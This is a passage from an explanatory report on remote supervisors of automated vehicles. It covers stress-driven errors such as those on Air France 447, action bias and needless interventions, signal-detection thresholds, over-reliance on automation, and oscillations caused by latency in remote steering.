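Stress doesn't distort every kind of choice. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, gave 120 people a choice of gambles, sometimes after a cold pressor test, in which people hold a hand in icy water. Stress did not change their choices. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined 11 studies of whether stressed people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to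 0.20, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

Other researchers still consider the link between stress and risky choice real but small, and the introduction to *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task* describes it that way. The disagreement is about preferences involving money. A supervisor in an emergency has to find out what is happening and which action is safe, a task closer to Doroc's puzzles than to a gamble. These results do count against the broad claim that stress makes people reckless.

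Stress may also make a bad decision harder to correct. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stressed people were worse at telling their correct decisions from their incorrect ones. A supervisor in that state may feel as sure of a wrong command as of a right one and so see no reason to recheck it.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

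| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft begins to roll right. The co-pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
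| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

The aircraft rolled by more than eight degrees in two seconds. The co-pilot countered the roll by moving the stick almost from one stop to the other, and within about ten seconds he had also raised the nose to 11 degrees. Everyone on board died. The BEA attributes the size of the first control inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

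Startle doesn't explain why he went on pulling for so long. The BEA found this much harder to understand than his first reaction, and offered several possible reasons. The roll may have taken up most of his attention, leaving little for the angle of the nose. He had also wanted to climb in the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and may have carried out that plan without quite deciding to.

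He may also have held on to a wrong explanation. The BEA thinks he may have mistaken the noise and shaking for signs of high speed and believed the aircraft was flying too fast. Almost a minute after the second stall warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust. Slowing down and raising the nose make sense when an aircraft is flying too fast, but they make a stall worse.

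Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began, and the BEA can't rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning. They may also have heard it and dismissed it. The warning later stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the system to treat as valid. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again, so the correct action appeared to bring back the problem.

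The other co-pilot did notice the climb and told his colleague to descend. The nose came down somewhat, and he went back to looking for the fault. He then switched the source of the speed reading on his colleague's display just before the original source recovered, which unintentionally kept a wrong speed on the screen for longer.

The captain was in much the same position as a remote assistant who takes an alert from a queue. He arrived more than a minute and a half into the emergency, hadn't seen how it began and, like the co-pilots, didn't identify the stall. The BEA thinks he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but the urgency and the stress in his colleague's voice prevented that.

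Both co-pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise showed no failure messages, whereas the real event produced a stream of them. Neither pilot recognised the problem as the one they had practised, and neither called for the procedure.

Startle was not the only cause of the crash. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's list of causes, in which the inconsistent airspeeds come before the "inappropriate control inputs". The BEA also compared 17 other events in similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and many thought the stall warning made no sense, but they survived. Such confusion is evidently common in these events and usually ends less badly.

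The pilots of flight 447 were on board, so they felt the aircraft move, heard ice hitting the windscreen and were in mortal danger. The first pull on the stick may have been partly a response to movement that a remote driver would not feel. The later errors are more relevant to remote supervision, because someone at a screen can also trust a misleading display, dismiss an alarm that doesn't fit their understanding of the situation, or join an emergency too late to know how it started.

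### Fast decisions that work

A quick, disorderly search for information can work better under stress than a systematic one, although stress researchers often treat it as a fault. In *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), Johnston, Driskell and Salas trained people to perform a simulated naval radar task either by examining the information systematically or by scanning it quickly in no fixed order. The quick scanners did better under both normal and high stress, presumably because a full search took too long for the time available.

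This is a good reason not to make a remote supervisor check every camera in turn when they have only ten seconds. But the radar task used the same few kinds of information repeatedly. In an accident, the decisive detail may appear on only one camera, and a supervisor who scans rapidly could miss it.

When the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s, he found that they seldom compared options. A commander usually recognised the type of fire, thought of one action, imagined how it would turn out and ordered it if nothing seemed likely to go wrong. A fast habitual response can therefore reflect expertise, and forcing an expert to list alternatives could use up the time in which the first idea would have worked.

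Klein later examined the limits of such intuition with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors of judgement. They concluded that it is reliable only where situations follow regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Remote assistants meet these conditions for the obstacles they see every day, but not for a person trapped under a vehicle, which most assistants will never see.

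People can also match a situation to the wrong pattern. The BEA considers it possible that the co-pilot flying the Air France aircraft remembered a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. That angle was far too steep at 38,000 feet. He may have felt much as a fire commander does when recognising a familiar kind of fire.

Claims about panic have weaker support. Moran (2024), in *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, writes that drivers who have stopped paying attention commonly overcorrect and panic, but cites no study. Since the 1950s, Enrico Quarantelli and other disaster sociologists have found that people caught in fires and earthquakes rarely panic in the sense of losing self-control and fleeing without regard for others. They more often help one another, and many are slow to leave.

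That research makes panic a poor default explanation for overreaction, though it concerns people escaping from danger and doesn't show how accurately a frightened driver steers. The Air France co-pilots kept talking to each other and trying remedies, and the BEA describes their cooperation as "willing but chaotic". A remote supervisor who halts a whole fleet may likewise be acting calmly on a mistaken belief, so hiring only calm people would not prevent all such errors.

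Some professionals seem to function well under acute threat. *Adaptive Reconfiguration and Decision-Making Under Extreme Stress in High-Risk Professional Contexts* (2026) proposes a theory of how they do so, but offers no new data. The theory gives operators little help in choosing or training supervisors until someone tests it on people who work through a screen.

### Whether distance keeps a supervisor calm

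A remote supervisor can't be hurt in a crash, and there is some evidence that sitting safely at a screen limits stress. For the doctoral thesis *Performing when it matters* (2026), military personnel took part in simulated combat and, separately, stood at a great height in virtual reality. The virtual height reliably caused stress, but the more complex combat simulation did not. Heating the room during the combat simulation changed heart rates but not levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

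The soldiers knew, however, that nobody could die in the simulation, while the Cruise assistant who saw a woman land on the front of a car knew she was real. Surveys of US Air Force drone crews by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found post-traumatic symptoms in a small share of operators, many of whom worked far from any battlefield. These surveys measured lasting distress rather than reactions in the first seconds, but they show that physical distance doesn't always keep people emotionally detached.

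For a remote supervisor, fear of blame may also replace some of the fear of injury. Doroc and colleagues used a standard laboratory stress test in which participants give a speech and do arithmetic. The participants are in no physical danger, and their stress comes largely from performing in front of people who are judging them. Cameras and logs record a remote supervisor's work, and the supervisor knows that investigators may later review the recordings. This could make the supervisor hesitate, or order a drastic stop because it will look cautious afterwards.

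The lack of physical sensation has mixed effects. A remote driver who doesn't feel a lurch is less likely to jerk the wheel in response. But sensation also helps people notice when they have misunderstood a situation, and a supervisor who sees a smooth picture may go on believing that a damaged vehicle is driving normally. Physical cues can also be misread. The shaking of the Air France aircraft was a sign of the stall, but the pilot may have taken it for excessive speed.

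Unfamiliarity probably makes emergencies harder for the remote supervisor. An assistant who takes an alert from a queue may start with expectations based on the last vehicle they handled. In Landman's experiment, a false expectation and a glance away from the instruments were enough to disrupt a procedure that pilots had practised the same day.

Distance probably reduces startle and fear for one's own safety, but does little to prevent surprise. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because the experiments with pilots, students and soldiers did not measure the stress of a remote supervisor during a real emergency.

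Operators of large fleets could collect such measurements. Landman's pilots wore chest electrodes and a small skin sensor, and supervisors could wear similar equipment on ordinary shifts until enough serious alerts had occurred. Rehearsed emergencies would be quicker to study, but the combat simulation suggests they may not produce the stress researchers want to measure.

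## Intervening when no intervention is needed

Supervisors can also intervene needlessly when they are calm and have plenty of time. A robotaxi that has been stopped outside a station for 40 seconds may be waiting while a passenger loads a suitcase, or its software may have failed. The forward camera shows much the same picture in both cases, so a supervisor relying on it may intervene when the car is only waiting for the passenger.

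### Why people prefer to act

Action bias is a preference for acting over waiting, even when waiting would work as well or better. *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (Patt and Zeckhauser, 2000) treats it as a useful habit that people carry into situations where the usual reasons for acting no longer apply.

The best-known evidence comes from football. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so goalkeepers have to choose a move before seeing where it is going. They jumped to one side on 94% of the kicks, although kickers sent 29% to the centre. Goalkeepers stopped 6 of the 18 kicks for which they stayed in the centre, compared with about one in seven or eight when they jumped.

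That comparison overstates the benefit of staying still, because 10 of those 18 kicks happened to go to the centre. If the kicks had followed the overall pattern, the same data imply that staying would have stopped about 17% of them and jumping 11% or 12%.

Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the jumping with norm theory, which holds that a bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine having done the normal thing instead. Doing nothing is usually normal, so people tend to regret a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. For goalkeepers, though, jumping is normal. The researchers also surveyed 32 professional goalkeepers. According to the British Psychological Society, 15 said their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding a goal, and 11 of those, only about a third of all the goalkeepers surveyed, would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre.

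The football result is also disputed. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated kickers' choices as fixed, even though kickers would aim elsewhere if goalkeepers stayed in the centre more often. Its analysis, which includes 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, found that goalkeepers were close to their best strategy on average. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that experts act too much. Norm theory may still apply to remote supervisors, whose job is to step in when something goes wrong.

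### Which mistakes get noticed

When a supervisor stops a car needlessly, it usually drives on after a moment. Few people would check whether the stop was needed if nobody was hurt, whereas a missed emergency leads to an investigation. The supervisor may even believe that the stop prevented a crash.

Supervisors who hear mainly about missed emergencies could become more willing to intervene. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of experiments on searching for rare targets, describes a study in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed some targets. The participants then became more willing to report a target. Feedback in a control room would be truthful, but it could also emphasize misses.

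The public blames people for needless interventions that kill. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, whether it was a human or a machine.

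When both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the backup by failing to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine. They gave a machine in the main role an average blame rating of 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine. The difference in blame between human and machine disappeared in a further study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

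These judgements were about drivers on board, but a remote supervisor could reasonably expect similar treatment. A supervisor therefore has much more reason to fear missing an emergency than making a needless stop that harms nobody.

Drivers on board also feel pressure from the people around them. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, some of whom switched the automation off because they were embarrassed by its effect on other road users. Distance should reduce this pressure for a remote supervisor, though perhaps not if the vehicle's microphones pick up other drivers' horns.

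### The withheld alert

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested whether a visual alert would help people notice stuck vehicles. They expected people to miss more of them without the alert, but people instead intervened more often.

The study's 24 participants worked in a simulated control room at Coventry University. Each took part in four 15-minute sessions, watching 3, 5, 7 and 9 simulated vehicles on a 50-inch screen. They were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring before, according to Mechtraveller's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person safely monitor remotely?* The vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to spot any vehicle that was stuck or had stopped driving itself, and refer it to another remote operator, who was imaginary.

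The display showed the view ahead of each vehicle, a timer for how long it had been stationary and a text message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". If the software calculated that the vehicle needed help, the message included a request for help. Each video also had a coloured border. Bogg and Birrell told participants that green meant the vehicle had not stopped, amber meant it had stopped, probably temporarily, and red meant it might be unable to move again. The border turned amber after a vehicle stood still for 10 seconds.

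In each session, Bogg and Birrell altered one vehicle's last stop. The vehicle stood still for much longer than 10 seconds, but the border did not change colour. Half of these stops resembled situations meant to prompt an intervention, such as a vehicle not moving after the lights turned green. The other half were harmless and lasted about as long.

Participants intervened more often without the alert, both in stops meant to prompt an intervention (*Z* = −2.858, *p* = 0.004) and in harmless ones (*Z* = −3.166, *p* = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two results from the same people. Both differences were significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but these figures don't measure the size of either difference.

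The alert therefore reduced both unneeded and needed interventions. An operator who counted only the unneeded ones would think the alert a success and overlook the stuck vehicles that people did not help.

Bogg and Birrell also looked at all the harmless stops in the experiment, with and without the alert.

| Reason for the stop | Share of all unneeded interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
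| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians in the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

The text message had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when it requested an intervention and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not.

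Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra interventions to action bias and the Zeigarnik effect, the tendency of unfinished tasks to hold people's attention. In their explanation, a stationary vehicle creates tension that the supervisor can relieve by intervening, and the amber border reduces that tension by suggesting that the vehicle is aware of its situation.

### Reasonable grounds for suspicion

The participants may have been drawing sensible conclusions from the display. They had learned that the border turned amber after 10 seconds. If the timer read 40 seconds and the border was still green, the two conflicted, since green meant that the vehicle had not stopped. A supervisor could reasonably suspect that the software had failed. An amber border meant that the stop was probably temporary, so participants who left the vehicle alone were following their instructions.

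A long stop was also evidence of trouble. Stops meant to prompt an intervention lasted 51 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for harmless ones, so participants who noticed the difference would have been right to grow more suspicious as the timer ran. But passenger stops lasted nearly as long as the genuine problems, and the forward camera couldn't show whether anyone was still getting in. One participant said that as time passed without news, they began to doubt the stop was deliberate.

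The order of events could also explain this result. The altered stop was always the last one for that vehicle, so participants had been watching for longer and may have become tired, suspicious or eager to act. Bogg and Birrell could have ruled this out by withholding the alert at random points. Each participant also saw only two altered stops of each kind, which is very few for measuring one person's behaviour.

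Participants had little reason to hold back, because a needless referral carried no penalty and delayed no real passenger. Even so, they left 94% of vehicles alone when the message did not ask for help. A strong compulsion to act would probably have produced a lower figure. The experiment shows that people intervene more when a display leaves a stop unexplained, but it can't show how much of the increase is due to bias.

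Research on drivers also suggests that information affects how often people intervene. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that drivers switched off the automation less often when the car reported what it had detected, and they were no slower to take over when they had to.

People who supervise robots also respond to stalled progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on how robots can learn from human interventions, people took over after progress had levelled off or gone backwards for a while. The quality of the robot's latest action barely distinguished those moments from others.

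If uncertainty causes early interventions, people who know a system well should wait longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 27 people supervising a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to free itself, though one of them still thought afterwards that a little more patience would have been enough.

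The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered. Interventions by the experienced and intermediate groups increased its coverage compared with the robot working alone, but novices' interventions did not increase it significantly. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Novices still rated their confidence about as high as the experts did (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10).

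Only five participants were experienced, and the researchers had built a failure into every tunnel, so the results concern mistimed help more than unnecessary help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), by contrast, reports that operators improved the overall results in 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions, partly by freeing robots from trouble sooner. The Coventry stops and the tunnel exploration were both slow tasks in which people had time to wait, so neither shows how long a supervisor would hold back if a vehicle seemed about to hit someone.

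### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes decisions made from uncertain evidence. In remote supervision, a hit is intervening when a vehicle needs help, a miss is failing to intervene when it does, and a false alarm is intervening when it does not. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. A supervisor with a lower threshold has more hits but also more false alarms.

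Suppose that vehicles make 1,000 stops and need help in 50 of them. Suppose also, borrowing the Coventry percentages, that supervisors intervene in 92% of the stops where help is needed and 6% of the rest. They would help in 46 stops, miss 4 and intervene needlessly in 57 of the other 950. So 57 of their 103 interventions, or 55%, would be unneeded.

This is only an illustration. The Coventry percentages measure how often people followed the vehicle's message, which could be wrong, and the number of stops that need help is invented because the companies keep such figures secret.

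As the example shows, most of a careful supervisor's interventions can be unneeded if few stops require help. If only 5 of the 1,000 stops needed help, the same supervisor would make about 5 useful interventions and 60 unneeded ones. The share of unneeded interventions will therefore rise as the software improves and fewer vehicles get stuck, even if the supervisor's judgement stays the same.

A supervisor's ability to tell the two kinds of stop apart is separate from the threshold. The usual measure of this ability is *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the example, *d*′ is 1.41 − (−1.55), or 2.96. In the table, *d*′ stays fixed and only the threshold changes. This assumes that the evidence for the two kinds of stop follows bell curves of equal width.

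| Threshold | Vehicles helped | Vehicles missed | Unneeded interventions | Unneeded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 173 | 78% |
| As in the example | 46 | 4 | 57 | 55% |
| High | 41 | 9 | 19 | 32% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one helps three more vehicles but adds 116 unneeded interventions. That could be worthwhile if a miss might kill someone and a needless intervention only delays a passenger, but not if each needless intervention meant an abrupt stop on a fast road.

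The best threshold for intervening depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a vehicle needs help, *M* is the harm from a miss and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, intervening is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the supervisor should act whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 5%. Most interventions could then be unneeded even if the supervisor is unbiased. This rule assumes that the intervention works, which would have to be checked in a full estimate of its benefit.

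A supervisor has an action bias when their threshold for intervening is too low, given the harm that needless and missed interventions cause. An operator can't diagnose this bias just by counting needless interventions. Training supervisors to wait would raise the threshold, but only better information or greater skill would reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

### Trusting a system that is wrong

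Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and leave a failing system alone. This can happen through over-reliance on automation, which means accepting what a system does or recommends without enough checking. The Coventry participants followed the vehicle's message 94% of the time when it made no request, so they would have missed most failures that the software had not detected.

In May 2016, a Tesla driving on Autopilot was in a fatal crash after a lorry turned across its path. According to Tesla's statement, quoted by Awad and colleagues, neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, and neither braked.

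Drivers may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their readiness to respond and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

Withholding a warning had the opposite effect on drivers from the one Bogg and Birrell found among supervisors. UC Davis' simulator study, *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, found that the probability of a collision was 6% for drivers who received a timely warning and up to 52% for those who did not. The Coventry supervisors could see that a vehicle had stopped, and a timer confirmed it, whereas the drivers were in moving cars, where nothing looked wrong until the hazard was close.

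Which mistake a supervisor is more likely to make may therefore depend on how easy the failure is to see. Supervisors are prone to intervene when a vehicle stands still, even if it is waiting for good reason, but they see little reason to step in when it drives smoothly towards a person it has not detected. The second case is closer to a road emergency, and there the evidence points more to missed interventions than to needless ones.

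Feedback also affects how readily people report rare targets. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that observers are usually more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, though some experiments have found the reverse. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who learned after each picture whether they were right became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without that feedback, the effect disappeared, with a slight reversal that was not statistically significant.

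A supervisor who learns the outcome of every alert may therefore grow used to harmless ones and miss the rare emergency, while one who hears only about missed emergencies may gradually start to intervene needlessly. These studies used still pictures and many quick decisions, so they can suggest the direction of an effect in a control room but not its size.

How often supervisors intervene unnecessarily may also depend on how many vehicles they watch. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the main report on the Coventry project, found that people watching only three vehicles tended to micro-manage them.

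Assistants who take alerts from a queue have fewer chances to intervene unprompted, but they may answer a question that the software was about to resolve. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo says advice arrives within seconds on average. If a car would have resolved a question in five seconds, an assistant who answers in three has intervened unnecessarily, though probably harmlessly.

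### When an unneeded intervention does harm

A needless stop in moving traffic can cause a crash, whereas a needless referral for a car that is already parked wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake firmly, at 6.5 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of at least 20 metres to avoid a collision. If only the robotaxi brakes more gently, at 2 metres per second squared, a gap of just over 3 metres is enough. An order to stop at once could therefore cause an injury that an order to slow down would avoid.

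Where a car stops matters as much as the braking itself. A car that stops on a level crossing creates a danger that did not exist while it was moving. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which automated vehicles stopped and could not continue. In many of them, police or fire crews had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Those vehicles had failed, but a vehicle that a supervisor halts needlessly could also obstruct emergency crews if it does not restart promptly.

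Needless commands can also disrupt vehicles that work as a group. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), people supervised a network of simulated unmanned vehicles whose software proposed new plans. Those who ignored the software's prompts and kept ordering new plans themselves increased their workload and made the network perform worse.

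A needless takeover is riskier than needless advice because it replaces software that was handling the situation with a remote driver who may not yet understand it. Until the driver hands control back, the vehicle's path depends on how well they can steer from a distance.

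## Over-correcting a vehicle through a delayed link

A remote driver steers by a picture that is already out of date, and each command then takes time to reach the vehicle. The sum of these two delays, the round-trip latency, hardly matters at walking pace. At higher speeds, it can turn a firm correction into a series of swings from side to side, even when the driver has understood the scene and chosen the right manoeuvre.

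### How a correction becomes a swing

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a remotely driven car half a metre to the right of the centre of its lane. The video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the driver, who needs another 0.3 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports about the same two transmission delays over a real wireless network.

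The car therefore starts to respond 0.7 seconds after the gust. The table shows what happens next if the driver corrects firmly and keeps reacting to the position on the screen.

| Time since the gust | Where the car is | Where the screen shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 0.5 m right of centre, starting to move left | 0.5 m right |
| 1.0 seconds | Almost at the centre | 0.5 m right |
| 1.3 seconds | 0.4 m left | Almost at the centre |
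| 1.7 seconds | 0.8 m left, the end of the first swing | 0.5 m left |
| 3.0 seconds | 1.2 m right, the end of the second swing | 0.8 m right |
| 4.3 seconds | 1.7 m left, the end of the third swing | 1.2 m left |

After one second, the car has nearly reached the centre, but the screen still shows it half a metre to the right, so the driver keeps steering left. By the time the screen shows the car near the centre, it is already 0.4 metres too far left. The driver then steers right just as firmly, and the car overshoots to the right. Each swing is almost 50% larger than the one before. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so the car crosses the line on its second swing.

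The driver could have avoided this by turning the wheel less, or by making one correction and waiting to see its effect. But waiting is hard when the car is off course and the screen shows no improvement.

Aviation engineers call this behaviour pilot-induced oscillation when it happens in an aircraft. Even a skilled pilot can cause it, because a correction that works well with a short delay can be far too strong with a longer one.

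### Urgency and delay

The crossover model describes how people steer when they continuously correct an error. The engineers Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel set it out in a 1974 monograph for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. People adapt to whatever they are controlling, so the combination of person and vehicle behaves in much the same way across many vehicles. MathWorks, whose engineering software includes the model, gives it as

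*Y*ₚ*Y*c = *ω*c e^(−*τs*) / *s*

Here *Y*ₚ represents the pilot and *Y*c the aircraft. The total delay is *τ*, and *ω*c is the crossover frequency. The variable *s* is a standard device for describing how a system responds to slow and fast changes, and dividing by it means that a correction builds up over time. For the car in the example, the model amounts to a simple rule:

sideways speed now = −*ω*c × (distance from the centre *τ* seconds ago)

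The crossover frequency measures how urgently a person corrects. A driver half a metre off course moves the car back at 1 metre per second if the crossover frequency is 2 radians per second, and at 1.5 metres per second if it is 3. Drivers correct weaving well when it is slower than the crossover frequency and poorly when it is faster.

Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on how far the corrections lag behind the error. If a car weaves regularly from side to side, this lag can be measured in degrees, with each full weave counted as 360. Steering changes the car's sideways speed first and its position only gradually, so even an instant correction lags a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the error. Delay adds to this lag. If the total reaches 180 degrees, the correction pushes the car the same way as the weave and keeps the weave going.

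The phase margin is the number of degrees left before that happens:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × *ω*c × *τ*

The factor of 57.3 converts radians to degrees. The swings die away if the margin is positive, continue at the same size if it is zero, and grow if it is negative. The next table applies the formula to drivers on board, with a human delay of 0.3 seconds, and to remote drivers, who also have a round-trip latency of 0.4 seconds. It includes the first overshoot after a half-metre push.

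| Driver | Crossover frequency | Total delay | Phase margin | First overshoot | Later swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On board, calm | 2 rad/s | 0.3 s | 56° | 0.06 m | Die away quickly |
| On board, urgent | 3 rad/s | 0.3 s | 38° | 0.2 m | Die away |
| Remote, calm | 2 rad/s | 0.7 s | 10° | 0.45 m | Shrink by about 15% each time |
| Remote, urgent | 3 rad/s | 0.7 s | −30° | 0.8 m | Grow |

A driver correcting with the same urgency would keep control on board but lose it from a distance. A driver on board could correct at up to 5.2 radians per second before losing control, but the remote driver's limit is 2.2. The calm remote driver is already close to that limit, so correcting slightly harder or a brief network slowdown could be enough to cause a loss of control.

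The urgent remote driver would still have a negative margin, −13 degrees, if the driver's own delay were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.3. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical human delay.

The National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) associates severe aircraft oscillations with urgent, aggressive and precise control, and stresses that they are rare. A pilot may fly an aircraft for years without trouble until a task demands quick, exact corrections. Similarly, hours of calm remote driving would be poor evidence of how a vehicle will behave in an emergency.

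### Where the model stops applying

The crossover model describes continuous tracking, such as holding a lane or following a curve. MathWorks warns that the model doesn't apply to sudden, separate inputs, so the overshoots in the table are only illustrations. A real driver may at first respond to a gust differently from the model, then settle into continuous correction.

A delayed link makes a single emergency stop start later, but there are no later corrections to go wrong. At 30 mph, a round-trip latency of 0.4 seconds adds 5.4 metres to the distance a car covers before it stops, which could determine whether it hits someone. Braking can become a tracking task, however, if the driver tries to stop at a particular line. A driver who presses the pedal and sees no effect may press harder, and the car then receives both commands.

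Speed also matters in a way the formula does not show, because the same turn of the wheel moves a fast car sideways much more quickly than a slow one. At 2 mph, a car travels only 36 centimetres during a round-trip signal delay of 0.4 seconds, so a driver can stop and look before a small error becomes a large one.

People can also change how they steer, whereas the model's driver keeps applying the same rule. According to *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023), operators cope with slight delays by predicting how the vehicle will respond, but performance deteriorates when the video arrives more than 200 milliseconds late. Prediction takes practice with the specific vehicle and delay. A remote driver who has just taken over has had little time to adjust, and people under stress tend to fall back on habits, which most will have formed in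 cars with no delay.

### Experiments with added delay

In the most widely cited experiment, from 2019, Neumeier and colleagues compared remote driving with added latencies of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that an extra 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. An extra 300 milliseconds clearly did in complicated tasks, such as steering round pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

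Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then ran their own simulator study at the Technical University of Munich, in which 25 people drove a route with roadworks, pedestrians, rolling obstacles and swerving vehicles. The equipment already had a round-trip latency of about 413 milliseconds, from a movement of the steering wheel to its effect on the screen. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to this and varied the video quality.

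Drivers reversed steering direction more often with the longer delay, as the crossover model would predict. These reversals are a sign of extra corrections rather than of lost control. Drivers also crashed 2.29 times as often with the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with either a modest fall in crashes or a large rise. Average speed did not differ significantly between the two delays.

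With a round-trip delay of roughly 700 milliseconds plus a human delay of 0.3 seconds, the model limits the crossover frequency to 1.6 radians per second. Most of these drivers evidently stayed in control, so they must have been correcting gently or predicting well. They also averaged only about 14 mph. The study doesn't show whether they could have corrected as gently in a real emergency, since they had practised with the simulator and knew that trouble was coming.

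Software that can't adapt does much worse. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had an automatic lane-keeper steer a simulated car from a separate computer at a target speed of 19 mph. The lane-keeper steered by the delayed video without allowing for the delay. They ran it 30 times in each of six conditions.

| Video to the lane-keeper, one-way | Commands to the car, one-way | Approximate round trip | Runs completed |
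|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | 9 ms | 70 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | 9 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | 9 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | 9 ms | 295 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 295 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

According to the paper, the collapse occurs between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way video delay, but those figures include only the delay the researchers added. The table gives the measured delays, which also include the time needed to encode and send the video.

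Two of the conditions had a round trip of about 295 milliseconds, split differently between video and commands. The lane-keeper completed 11 of 30 runs in one and 9 of 30 in the other, a difference that could be chance. This fits the crossover model, in which only the total delay matters. A 2006 experiment by Luck and colleagues with remotely controlled ground vehicles also found that the direction of the delay made no difference.

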